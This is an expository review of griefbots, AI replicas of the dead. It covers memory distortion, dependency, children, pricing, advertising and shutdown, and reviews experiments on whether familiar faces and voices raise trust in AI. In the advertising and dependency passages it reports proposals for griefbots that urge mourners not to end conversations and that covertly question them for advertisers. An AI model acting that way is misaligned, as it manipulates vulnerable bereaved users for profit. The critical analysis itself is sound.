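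This is a good answer for adults who set up their own griefbot and know roughly how it works. It works less well for the woman in Colorado who thanked her grandmother for keeping a promise to visit. The researchers had told her the system was a simulation, but she may have felt that her grandmother was reaching her through it. Baxter, in *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?*, cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of Americans said a dead relative had contacted them. A label saying "this is AI" doesn't contradict that belief, because someone can accept that a company runs the software and still think her grandmother chose the words.

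Griefbots also differ from fiction because their factual accuracy can matter to the user. A granddaughter, for example, may want to know whether her grandmother really wore a scarf.

### Do they rewrite memories?

One of Li and Lan's interviewees, a 29-year-old woman, showed an old photograph to the griefbot of her grandmother. The reply described a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the software had invented it, but she had no obvious way to find out. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published in November 2026.

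Users also distort memories themselves. Another woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. A griefbot makes this easier, since users decide which details to put in and the conversations keep returning to those details.

One reply is that human memory has never been exact. People idealised the dead long before software existed, and families repeat stories about things that never happened. Some users also feel they remember the dead better. A 19-year-old told Li and Lan that her vague memories of her grandmother had deepened through the conversations.

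The reply is right that distortion is nothing new, but a forgetful aunt was probably there, and her sister can contradict her. A griefbot can generate a vivid detail about any photograph, in the grandmother's own manner, with no information about the day it was taken. An experiment that Pat Pataranutaporn, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published in 2025 gives some reason for concern. They showed 200 people a set of pictures, then showed some of them versions that AI had altered or animated. People who saw animated versions of altered pictures reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again. Memories of pictures seen shortly before are probably easier to change than childhood memories, though, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with griefbots.

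Sometimes a change in how a mourner sees the dead person could count as either healing or distortion. A writer for Scientific American made a griefbot from a dozen or so of his father's emails and letters and a 100-word description. When he asked why his father had always been so selfish, the simulated father replied that he had grown up fighting for his share, and that "it's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The writer felt more empathy for his father afterwards, which is the sort of effect Neimeyer hopes for. But his father never gave that explanation, so the new view of him may be fairer than the old one or only more comfortable.

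A provider could reduce the problem by marking on screen which statements come from the source material. Users who want to feel they are talking to their grandmother will probably dislike the labels, just as some participants in Colorado disliked the narrator.

### Do they prolong grief?

Lindemann (2022) argues in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* that griefbots can harm mourners' well-being because they shape emotions during a process that takes time. Mourners are already torn between acknowledging the loss and denying it, and a griefbot might push them towards denial. Scientific American mentions a proposal to treat griefbots as medical devices, for use only in doctors' offices under professional supervision.

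The main counterevidence is that many users stop using griefbots on their own. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most of the mourners in her study talked to their chatbots for less than a year and used them to get through the first, most intense stage of grief. Barbeau used his simulation for a few months.

The first stage of grief may also be the most dangerous time to use a griefbot. O'Connor considers newly bereaved people especially vulnerable because they often half believe the person is still there. Barbeau, who had waited eight years, wouldn't recommend a simulation like his to someone still actively grieving. The interviews contradict this advice less than Xygkou's summary suggests. Four of the ten mourners turned to a chatbot within about two months of the death, and three of those used Replika, which was not designed to copy anyone. Of the four mourners who built replicas of the dead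 person, three did so a year or more after the loss. Comfort from an invented friend in the first weeks doesn't show that an imitation of the dead person would be equally harmless.

Only some mourners are likely to become dependent. About one in ten bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning and distress last more than six or twelve months, depending on the diagnostic criteria. Neimeyer estimates that 7 to 10% of the bereaved are persistently anxious about their relationships, and he thinks they are the most likely to use a griefbot addictively. If he is right, a service could seriously harm hundreds of its customers even if thousands of others were content with it.

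Some users try to protect themselves. One of Li and Lan's interviewees avoided treating the griefbot as his real friend because he didn't want to get hurt again. Errors also helped users keep their distance, since an illogical reply or a wrong memory reminded them that they were talking to software. Barbeau said that the mistakes stopped him from becoming too absorbed. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they will remove some of this protection. Providers could replace it with reminders that the user is talking to software, or with limits on daily use. O'Connor worries that they will instead borrow tricks from social networks, such as having the griefbot ask the user not to end the conversation.

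### 2wai's advertisement and children

In November 2025 the start-up 2wai released an advertisement for its avatars. In it, a pregnant woman tells her mother over the phone that the baby is kicking, and her mother suggests humming to him. The next scene reveals that the woman is talking to an avatar her mother made before she died. The baby, Charlie, grows up talking to the avatar. On his way home from school he tells it about a crush, and years later he shows it a scan of his own unborn child.

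Many viewers found the advertisement creepy. Mason Geyser, 2wai's chief executive, told Baxter that the company wanted to start a debate. He said he would not want such a relationship himself and mainly wanted his children to hear his grandmother's stories. 2wai's app already offers something close to this, because a user can restrict an avatar to the person's own words. An advertisement for that feature would have shown Charlie listening to stories, without the advice about his crush.

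Charlie's grandmother chose to make the avatar and his mother chose to use it, but Charlie was too young to choose. He also has no memories of his grandmother to compare with the avatar. An adult who remembers the dead person would notice a wrong pet name, but Charlie would assume his grandmother talked the way the avatar does.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's adults-only rule would keep Charlie from using the avatar. Science News describes another of their imaginary companies, Paren't, which makes bots of dying or dead parents as companions for young children, who may not fully understand what the bots are. Manning, whose sister died when they were both children, told CU Boulder that it scares him to imagine his 11-year-old self alone late at night with ChatGPT answering as his sister.

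An adults-only rule has drawbacks too. It would end the supervised conversations between the engineer's daughter and the chatbot of her grandfather, which sound more like looking through an album together than like Charlie's private talks. A rule against unsupervised use by children would be better targeted, although no provider can easily tell whether a parent is in the room. There is also little research on children, who took part in only 15 of the 169 trials of grief treatments in the review.

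Dying parents can leave letters or videos instead of an avatar. A clinical psychologist whom Baxter interviewed advises patients who do this to concentrate on the first years after their death and then leave their relatives space to live without them. She sees no need for a message on an eightieth birthday, whereas the avatar in the advertisement stays throughout Charlie's life.

### Prices and advertising

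Geyser told Baxter that 2wai would never delete a customer's avatar for nonpayment. Customers would pay for talk time, since each conversation costs the company money. He had not announced a price, but Baxter mentions estimates of $20 a month. At that rate, 30 years of conversations would cost $7,200.

Charging by use is fair in that people who rarely talk to the avatar pay little, but it also means that 2wai earns most from the customers who can't stop. A flat fee would remove the incentive to encourage heavy use, though the company would lose money on its heaviest users. Either way, the customer is in a weak position if the price goes up, because a mourner may feel that leaving means abandoning her mother. She could rebuild the replica elsewhere if she still had the original recordings and messages, so providers should let customers download everything they uploaded.

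Advertising offers another source of income. In Michigan Public's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive*, Alex Quinn, whose company owns the video archive service StoryFile, said he didn't want a dead grandmother to say anything inauthentic. This seems to rule out the food delivery recommendations that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagined. But he was "absolutely interested" in commercial breaks during conversations. He also said avatars could "probe for information", for example by asking which athlete the user likes best and which jerseys might interest them.

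Of the ways a griefbot can advertise, the commercial break is the least troubling because the user can see that it is an advertisement. Questions asked on behalf of advertisers are worse in one respect than open recommendations, because a mourner may not notice their commercial purpose. People tell griefbots things they hide from their friends, and a question about a son's hobbies sounds like affection when it comes from a replica of his dead father.

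The AI researcher James Hutson expects people to get used to advertising by griefbots, as they got used to commercials on paid streaming services. He points out that the dead have appeared in advertisements before, as when a digitally altered Fred Astaire danced with a vacuum cleaner in a 1997 commercial, ten years after his death. But that commercial went out to everyone and could not respond to what a viewer had said about missing him. The lawyer Jeffrey Rosenthal says it isn't clear whether the software company, the advertiser or the owner of the rights would be liable if a griefbot of a grandmother began advertising to her family. A simple rule would ban advertising and the collection of data for advertisers in any conversation with a griefbot, and let providers charge openly instead.

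### Shutdown and retirement

2wai's promise never to delete an avatar depends on the company's finances, because an avatar can't run if nobody pays for the servers. A griefbot can also change while its company stays in business, because the company may replace the language model behind it. Project December has used several models since 2020.

Companion chatbots give some idea of how a shutdown affects users. After the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed its users. Some mourned as they would a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Users of a griefbot would be losing an imitation of someone whose death they had already grieved. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) discusses how to design psychologically safe endings for relationships with chatbots. It cites the psychologist Pauline Boss's work on ambiguous loss, her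 term for losses without a clear ending, such as when a soldier goes missing. A griefbot that disappears overnight because its company goes bankrupt could leave users with a similar uncertainty.

The retirement procedures that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend might include a digital funeral or another ceremony that suits the family's culture. A ceremony gives users a date and a chance to say goodbye, which many never had with the person. The engineer might like his daughters to attend. Other users would find a funeral for software absurd, or feel that it treats the griefbot as a second person who can die, so the ceremony should be optional. Any last message should be optional too, because a son could remember those invented words better than anything his mother said.

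When a griefbot service closes, advance notice matters more than the form of the goodbye. A provider could warn users months ahead and return the original recordings together with transcripts of their conversations, clearly marked as generated. It could also turn off the generating model first and keep the recordings available for a while, as an archive where the family could still hear what the person really said.

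## Whether a familiar face or voice makes people trust an AI system more

Mourners want a griefbot to sound like the person they lost, but the likeness could make them believe its answers too easily. Suppose a widower asks a replica of his wife about a lump on his neck. He might trust the answer because he hears it in the voice of someone whose advice he took for 40 years, even though a language model generated it.

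Researchers have run a few experiments on whether a familiar face or voice changes what people think of an AI system, and fewer on whether it changes how they behave. The results conflict.

### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is a user's belief that a system is competent and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance means acting on what the system generates. If a widower cancels a doctor's appointment because a replica of his late wife called a lump harmless, he is relying on it. Deference means accepting what the system says because of who it appears to be rather than the reasons it gives. If the same reassurance from an anonymous chatbot would also have made him cancel, he relied on the replica but did not defer to his wife's likeness.

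People can rate a system as trustworthy and still ignore its advice. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp. Participants reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

Psychologists have a simple measure of reliance for questions with a numerical answer. People make an estimate, hear some advice and then give a final estimate. The weight they put on the advice is

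(*final estimate* − *first estimate*) / (*advice* − *first estimate*)

An experiment can measure deference to a familiar voice by comparing how much weight people give the same advice in that voice and in a stranger's. If a woman guesses that a tower is 100 metres tall, hears 200 and settles on 150, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If she gives the same advice a weight of 0.5 in her mother's voice and 0.3 in a stranger's, the difference of 0.2 is her deference to her mother's voice. Some of the advice should be wrong, because people who follow good advice from a familiar voice may have noticed that it was good.

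It also matters whose likeness the researchers use. Several of the best-known experiments cloned the participant's own voice, so these results are a poor guide to how people respond to a replica of someone else. In experiments on scam calls, the person who answers believes a relative is on the line, and so trusts the relative rather than an AI system.

### How a likeness could raise trust

The simplest explanation is that a familiar voice reminds listeners of the person and what that person was like. A daughter who hears her mother's voice remembers that her mother was careful with money, and may expect careful advice from the machine. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, distinguish three possible results. In "identity activation", the voice only calls the person to mind. In "trait transfer", listeners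 also credit the machine with some of the person's qualities. In "person reconstruction", they judge the machine in nearly every respect much as they would judge the person.

Feelings about one person can also carry over to a stranger who resembles them. Psychologists call this transference, a term Freud used for patients who came to treat their analyst like a parent. In 2010 Michael Kraus and Serena Chen reported that a resemblance in facial features is enough to trigger it. Transference can also lower trust. For example, a man whose father belittled him may distrust an avatar whose jaw resembles his father's.

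A third explanation is that people tend to like and trust others who resemble themselves. In 2002 the psychologist Lisa DeBruine had people play a game for money with partners whose photographs she had altered. Players trusted a partner more often when the photograph resembled their own face. Resemblance to a famous person made no difference, so familiarity alone does not explain her result.

*Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, who traced people's liking for certain computer voices to similarity in personality rather than in vocal features.

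Mothers and daughters often look and sound alike, so a daughter might trust a replica of her mother because she recognizes it, loves her mother and resembles her. Trust in a replica of Albert Einstein would rest only on his reputation and whatever affection people feel for him.

### The professor in virtual reality

The most direct evidence that familiarity raises trust comes from a Purdue University study by Yang, Guo and Mousas, *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents* (2026). Participants interacted with AI agents in virtual reality. One agent looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor they knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both had the same knowledge of game development. Participants rated the copy of Howard as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers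 find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*.

The university's article does not give the number of participants or the size of the difference. It also includes remarks by Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, about people recognising their own glasses or hairstyle in an agent and hearing their own voice. Those remarks do not fit an experiment with a copy of Howard, so they are better left out of the evidence on familiar people.

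Participants knew Howard as an expert on game development, and the agents' knowledge covered the same subject. The higher ratings of his agent may therefore reflect respect for his expertise more than the comfort of a familiar face. A fairer test would also include people who had never met Howard, since his agent may have been more appealing than the generic one even to strangers.

The ratings are still worrying because participants who rated the copy of Howard as more knowledgeable than the other agent were wrong. A company could exploit the same mistake by giving a mediocre AI tutor the face of a respected teacher.

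Trust in such agents depends on more than likeness. *On the Intelligence and Knowledgeability of Virtual Agents* (2026), from the same laboratory, reports that an agent's intelligence and knowledge both changed how much people trusted it. Users who can check a replica's answers may therefore discover its limits, but the widower with the lump on his neck can't easily check them.

### Experiments with the listener's own voice

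The best behavioural evidence comes from a game in *Digital Lyrebirds*, by Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray. Eyal Zamir explains the design in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Each participant received $1.25 and could keep it or send all of it to a partner. A partner who received the money could either keep $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or take $2.50 and roll a die. The participant then got nothing if the die showed 1 and $3.50 otherwise.

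If the partner rolled, the participant could expect five-sixths of $3.50, or about $2.92. Participants who thought the partner was at least 43% likely to roll therefore did better, on average, by sending the money. But a selfish partner would never roll, because keeping the money paid a dollar more, so the decision depended on how much the participant trusted a stranger.

Participants phoned a number and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the researchers enough speech to clone their voices. Later, before deciding, they heard a message, supposedly from the partner, that urged them to send the money. Half heard it in a clone of their own voice and half in a random voice. The researchers also told half of the participants that the partner was another person and the other half that it was an AI agent.

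Participants who heard their own cloned voice were significantly more likely to send the money. They were risking real money, though not much, so this is better evidence about reliance than a rating would be. It is weak evidence about replicas of other people, though. People hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, which is why recordings of it sound odd to them. Some participants may therefore have trusted the voice without noticing whose it was, whereas a widower would recognize his wife's voice at once.

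University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice* describes research by Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and volume. Hyun and her team analysed more than 7,000 business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs succeeded more often when their timbre was closer to the investor's. The team also studied over 2,000 campaigns on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Because a campaign has no single listener, they compared each voice with the average voice of its target audience. Campaigns with a closer match tended to raise more money. In four experiments with advertisements, people placed more trust in voices similar to their own.

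The television and Kickstarter results are correlations. Two people with similar voices may also share a sex, an age or a home region, and any of these could influence an investor. The experiments address that problem better.

The university's article extends the finding to voices that "sound like people we know and trust", which goes further than the research. Hyun's team measured how close a voice was to the listener's own or to an average voice, and a clone of a friend's voice may not resemble either. The work suggests that a clone of a parent or sibling could persuade people partly because family members sound alike.

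*The Personalization Paradox* (2026) describes a study in which people assembled objects with guidance from a virtual instructor. One version of the instructor shared the user's personality type and gender and spoke in a clone of the user's voice, while the others matched fewer of these traits or none. The paper reports a trade-off between social presence, the sense of being with somebody, and efficiency at the task. This suggests that a likeness can make a system more engaging without making it more useful.

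### Clones of a lecturer and of online creators

Kuch and colleagues tested whether people's opinions of a familiar person carry over to a machine with that person's voice. In their first study, 17 students in Germany rated their own lecturer from memory. Each then rated the same virtual character twice, once with a clone of the lecturer's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. The character looked the same and spoke the same sentences both times.

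The researchers measured how far each student's ratings of the character, with the lecturer's voice and with a stranger's, were from that student's ratings of the lecturer. On average, the likability ratings were 1.96 points apart with the lecturer's voice and 2.56 with the stranger's. The agreeableness ratings were also closer with the lecturer's voice. The researchers found no reliable difference for competence or the other personality traits, and they did not ask about trust.

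Kuch and colleagues then repeated the test online with the voices of two social media creators. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient test after seeing the data. Of 208 people who began, 65 finished and passed the checks, which required them to know the creator's real name and to have watched or listened to that person within the past three months.

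The familiar voice did not bring ratings of trust, competence or likability reliably closer to those of the real person. Only extraversion ratings moved closer, as predicted, with the distance falling from 1.19 to 1.02. That result may be a false positive, because the researchers tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third.

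This is the best-designed evidence against an effect of familiar voices, but it tests a slightly different question from the Purdue study. If a participant distrusts a creator and that opinion carries over fully to the character, the character would be trusted less, yet the distance would still shrink. The result counts against people's opinions carrying over, but it doesn't directly compare how much people trusted the two voices. A sample of 65 is also likely to miss effects much smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

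Participants' comments explain some of the result. Many recognised the familiar voice and pointed out how the clone differed from the original. The most common complaint in both conditions was the character's stiff face. More people called the stranger's voice natural or pleasant than did so for the familiar one. Kuch and colleagues conclude that a known voice gives listeners a standard to judge the machine by, which can make its faults more noticeable.

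### Famous avatars and voting advice

A second null result comes from the Netherlands. Before the 2024 European elections, van Veggel, Liebrecht and Kamoen (2025), in *How Life-like Digital Humans in Voting Advice Applications Can Stimulate Young Voters*, tested chatbots that answer voters' questions about political topics. In one experiment, 81 students in academic education used a chatbot with no avatar, a well-known person as its avatar, or an unknown avatar. Another experiment, with 199 students in vocational education, also varied the avatar's expertise.

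Neither a famous face nor expertise improved students' opinions of the tool, their political outcomes or the way they used it. In the larger experiment, however, students found the unknown avatars eerier than the famous ones.

An effect may be hard to find in voting advice, because users want facts about party positions and the chatbot supplies these whatever it looks like. Recognising a celebrity is also very different from knowing someone personally. DeBruine's players did not trust partners who resembled famous people any more than other partners. The voting advice result and DeBruine's both give reason to doubt that an android of Philip K. Dick would persuade his readers of much.

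### Friends' voices and calls from relatives

Knowing a friend's voice is closer to how a mourner knows the voice of the dead, but friends are also harder to satisfy with a clone. For *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven of the speakers then rated clones and recordings of their own voice and their friend's. Another 47 people who knew none of the speakers also rated the voices.

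Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. The researchers suggest that cloning systems smooth out accents and mannerisms, which brings a voice closer to what strangers prefer but removes details that friends notice are missing. Listeners rated a clone higher on every scale the more it sounded to them like the real speaker.

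This experiment compares a friend's cloned voice with the friend's real voice, so it can't show whether people trust a friend's clone more than a stranger's. Participants also tended to prefer the friend's voice to their own, which is another reason not to substitute experiments with people's own voices for experiments with the voices of loved ones.

In 2021 Samantha Chan and colleagues asked 25 people about voice assistants that spoke like their friends or relatives. The participants found these assistants more persuasive than ones with commercial voices, but also eerier. Both reactions seem plausible for a griefbot, and it isn't clear which would have more influence on how people respond to its advice.

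Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025), in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, studied scam calls in cloned voices with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a simulated scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. Recipients found the calls highly persuasive, and participants thought such calls would work especially well in a supposed family emergency.

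Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often such calls would succeed, and the study did not compare the familiar voice with an unfamiliar one. The trusted number may explain much of the calls' success, because people often decide who is calling before they hear a word. The calls also depended on deception, whereas the widower knows that his wife is dead and does not have to be fooled about who is speaking.

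A much larger experiment found that scam calls can work without a familiar voice. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Overall, 16.5% complied, and up to 36% would or might have complied when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, and the best AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones.

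Heiding and colleagues compared voice models with each other and with human callers, but did not compare relatives' voices with strangers', so their result does not show whether familiarity makes a difference. It does show that a plea from a supposed relative can work without a familiar voice, so the success of a scam that uses a cloned voice does not prove that the cloning was responsible.

### Eeriness

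A near-perfect copy of a person could lose trust because people find it creepy. Hiroshi Ishiguro used this creepiness, known as the uncanny valley effect, to explain the hostile reaction to the artificial Hibari Misora. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies on whether the uncanny valley affects trust. Many found that people trust eerie agents less, and others found no effect.

They attribute part of the disagreement to how the studies were done. Most of the studies used still pictures or imaginary situations and asked for ratings. A convincing test needs several figures ranging from plainly artificial to fully human, with separate ratings of how human and how eerie each one seems. Comparing one robot with one person can't show whether the robot is in the uncanny valley. Some of the studies did not produce the eeriness they were meant to examine.

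They also point out that the fit between face, voice and behaviour may matter more than realism alone. Consistent with this, a few of Kuch and colleagues' participants complained that the familiar voice did not suit the character. Partial replicas risk the same mismatch. A widow who installs a clone of her husband's voice in a standard companion robot may find the robot's face harder to accept, and may trust the robot less, than if it had an ordinary synthetic voice.

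People can still trust a system they find eerie. The Dutch students found unknown avatars eerier but did not think worse of the tool. A replica that unsettles its owner may therefore keep influencing decisions.

### A body in the room

An android has an advantage over a chatbot because it shares a room with the user. In a 2011 experiment at Yale, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had a robot ask people to move some books and then throw some into a bin. People were more likely to follow the odd request to throw books away when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on live video. Jamy Li's 2015 review of several dozen experiments similarly found that physically present robots usually persuaded people better than the same robots on a screen or animated characters.

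The robot at Yale was plainly a machine and looked like nobody in particular. It is unknown whether an android with a dead husband's face would gain as much from being in the room. Its presence might make its requests harder to ignore, but its owner would also have more time to notice faults in its skin and movements.

The closest evidence again uses the participant's own voice. In a 2025 experiment, Kuch and other colleagues gave an android a clone of the user's voice. People liked the android more when its voice was similar to their own, whether or not they noticed the similarity, but people who like a robot won't necessarily follow its advice.

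### What happens when people know it is AI

Labelling a system as AI can lower people's opinion of it without changing how they behave. In Schanke, Burtch and Ray's game, people who knew their partner was an AI agent were about as willing to send it money as people who thought it was human. Laws and companies still often treat a label as the main protection against misleading AI.

Zamir notes that the researchers told participants about the bot, but not that its voice was cloned from their own. Participants might have reacted differently to a warning about the cloning. He thinks people should have a right to that information even if it doesn't change what they do.

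In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (2026), Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz asked 650 American adults to imagine that they had just had a dental implant. Everyone watched a video of the same instructions, given by a real woman, a realistic AI avatar or a cartoon-like avatar. Some of those who saw an avatar learned that AI had generated the video.

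Viewers were about equally likely to say they would follow the instructions after watching the real woman (an average of 6.52 on a seven-point scale) or the realistic avatar (6.53). Labelling the avatar made no reliable difference to this. Viewers understood the instructions equally well in every condition, but those who saw a labelled avatar were less willing to return to the same dentist than those who saw the real woman.

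The label itself may not have caused that reluctance. The researchers compared each avatar with the real woman, and the unlabelled avatars also scored lower than she did:

| Avatar | Willingness to return, without a label | Willingness to return, with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.15 points lower than for the real woman | 0.31 points lower |
| Cartoon-like | 0.51 points lower | 0.32 points lower |

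The label was associated with a larger drop for the realistic avatar and a smaller one for the cartoon-like avatar. The safest reading is that patients didn't much like a dentist who used avatars, and that labels had little consistent effect. Nearly everyone intended to follow the instructions, so no version of the video could have raised that intention much.

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either breast screening or psychotherapy. The message came from a human professional or from a realistic avatar of the same professional, clearly identified as AI. The women found the avatar eerier and less trustworthy, with average trust ratings of 5.08 for the avatar and 5.73 for the human on a seven-point scale. Their intention to act on the message was almost the same, at 4.82 and 4.72.

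Sartore and Signori's explanation is that when people's own health is at stake, they concentrate on the message and care less about who delivers it. That may be right, but they did not test a low-stakes message for comparison. The women may also have had settled views about breast screening that a single message would not change. Sartore and Signori cite another 2026 study in which AI avatars did lower people's intentions to get screened for cancer, so the question is still open.

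The professionals in both health experiments were strangers to the participants, so neither experiment can show whether a label reduces trust in a familiar face. Users of most griefbots would learn nothing new from the label, since they often built the replica themselves. Labels that mark which statements come from the source material might have more effect, and researchers could test whether they change how much weight people give a replica's advice.

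### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differ in so many ways that they hardly contradict one another.

| Experiment | Whose likeness | What people encountered | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A professor they knew | An agent in virtual reality | Ratings | Higher trust |
| *Digital Lyrebirds* | Their own | One spoken message | Money sent | More money sent |
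| Kuch and colleagues, first study | Their lecturer | 14 seconds of speech | Similarity to ratings of the lecturer | Closer on likability, not competence |
| Kuch and colleagues, second study | A creator they followed | 43 seconds of speech | Similarity to ratings of the creator | No closer on trust |
| van Veggel and colleagues | A well-known person | A voting-advice chatbot | Ratings and use of the tool | No benefit |
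| Rosi and colleagues | A friend | Voice samples | Ratings of clone and recording | Clone no better than recording |
| Sharevski and colleagues | A relative or friend | A phone call | Response to the call | Highly persuasive, no comparison |

Closeness to the person copied is one likely reason for the differences. The students in the Purdue and German studies had met their teachers, and both copies gained something from the likeness. The celebrity avatar and the creators' voices gained almost nothing. This pattern rests on few studies, one with only 17 participants. But it makes sense, because people who know somebody in person have more memories and feelings to carry over to a copy.

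People are also better at noticing flaws in a copied voice when they are close to the speaker, as the ratings by friends show. A spouse has the most affection to transfer to the copy but is also the best at recognizing a bad one. Which effect matters more probably depends on how good the copy is.

Of the possible reasons for the null results, poor fidelity will change fastest. Kuch and colleagues used two free voice-cloning systems and a character with a stiff face, and participants objected to both. Cloning has improved since those systems came out. If clumsy copies caused the null results, better replicas will have a stronger effect, and today's evidence will understate the risk. If people don't transfer their opinion of a person to a machine, better copies will make no difference. The ratings by friends favour the first explanation, because the clones that sounded most like the speaker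 did best, though people may also have judged the clones they liked to be more accurate.

Longer exposure could either raise or lower trust. Listeners infer personality traits from short samples of speech, but Kuch and colleagues think their clips of 14 and 43 seconds may have been too brief for stable impressions to form. Several of their participants doubted that they could judge the character's personality at all. Mourners may talk to a griefbot for months, which gives them time to grow fond of it but also to notice wrong answers and out-of-character remarks. Alipour and colleagues stress that trust develops and fluctuates as people keep using a system, which a single session cannot capture.

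The choice of outcome measure also matters. Trust ratings are easy to collect, and people can change them without consequence. The women who trusted an AI doctor less were just as ready to book an appointment, so a researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly expected them to be less willing to book.

Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, De Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) studied people who received conflicting guidance in mixed reality, which overlays virtual figures on the real world. They warn that people may follow an avatar because they have to choose quickly, not because they are committed to it. Someone who obeys a familiar voice in an emergency may therefore not trust it when they have more time to decide.

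### Replicas of the dead

None of these experiments was designed to test whether people trust a dead person's replica more than an ordinary chatbot. The Colorado study used text imitations of dead relatives, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone relied on what they read. The pilot test with the Soseki android might have shown whether people treat a famous novelist's replica differently, but the android's rude script spoiled the test. An Arizona judge responded warmly to a dead man's AI replica in court, but that is a single reaction with nothing to compare it to.

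There is little research on familiar likenesses of any kind, and even less on how they affect behaviour. *I don't like my avatar* (2025), which compares avatars of the viewer, an acquaintance and a stranger, describes familiarity as underexplored in avatar research. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that people performed better in a virtual-reality exercise game when the audience had familiar faces and voices. This shows that a likeness can affect what people do, but the audience was cheering players on, which is different from advising them.

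Findings about replicas of living people may not apply to replicas of the dead. A woman who doubts what her living father's replica has told her can call him and ask. After his death she has no way to check, and she may badly want the answer to have come from him. But she also knows that he died before the question arose, which might keep her from taking the replica's advice on a new mortgage as his. That effect might fade after a few months of conversation.

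Researchers could test the effect of a familiar voice on trust without putting mourners at much risk. Volunteers who already use a griefbot could answer general-knowledge questions, hear a suggestion in the dead person's voice or a stranger's, and then revise their answers. Some suggestions would be wrong, and the researchers would correct them at the end. Repeating the test with a living relative's voice would show whether the person's death affects the result.

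Such a test would leave out the decisions that matter most. No ethics committee would let researchers use a dead woman's voice to falsely reassure her widower about a lump, and people may be far more careful about their health than about the height of a tower. Researchers could instead ask users to share past conversations in which they sought advice, then find out what they did. This would show whether people already follow such advice on serious matters, though not whether the voice was the reason.

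## When a replica speaks for a dead person in public

Unlike a mourner who makes a griefbot, judges, voters and television audiences usually don't know what went into the replica they hear, and their decisions can affect people who had no part in making it. In May 2025 an Arizona judge praised an AI video of a dead man and then sentenced the man who had killed him. Seventeen months later, an appeals court threw out the sentence because of the video.

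### Attributed speech

Attributed speech means presenting words as a particular person's own when that person neither produced nor approved them. It happens to living people too, for example when a newspaper invents a quotation, but they can deny having said it.

When someone is quoted, they produced the words themselves, and anybody with the letter or the tape can check them. When an actor plays someone, a writer may have invented every line, but the audience can see that somebody else is performing. In 56 BCE the Roman lawyer Cicero wanted to shame Clodia, a witness against his client, so he scolded her in the role of her ancestor Appius Claudius, who had been dead for more than two centuries. The jurors could see Cicero and knew the speech was his.

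People who testify speak in their own names about what they know or believe, and others can ask how they know it. Chris's sister is testifying if she says "Chris would have forgiven him", but a clone of Chris's voice saying "I forgive him" is attributed speech if he never said it.

Politicians read out speeches that other people wrote, and few people call that fabrication. By reading a speech, a politician adopts it and has to answer for it. A dead person can't adopt or answer for the words a replica speaks. But using someone's cloned voice doesn't always attribute the words to that person. When Lucasfilm generates new lines for Darth Vader in James Earl Jones's voice, audiences attribute them to Vader rather than Jones.

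### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey was unarmed and had got out of his truck to walk towards Horcasitas's vehicle, according to an Associated Press story in The Akron Legal News. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

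Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 statements for the sentencing from people who had known him, but struggled to write her own. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, quotes her as saying that she did not forgive Horcasitas and wasn't "there yet", but could hear her brother's voice in her head forgiving him. So she wrote a script for her brother. Her husband and a business partner had a few days to turn it into a video, using a recording of about four and a half minutes and the photograph from his funeral. They removed the sunglasses from his hat, trimmed his beard and added a laugh.

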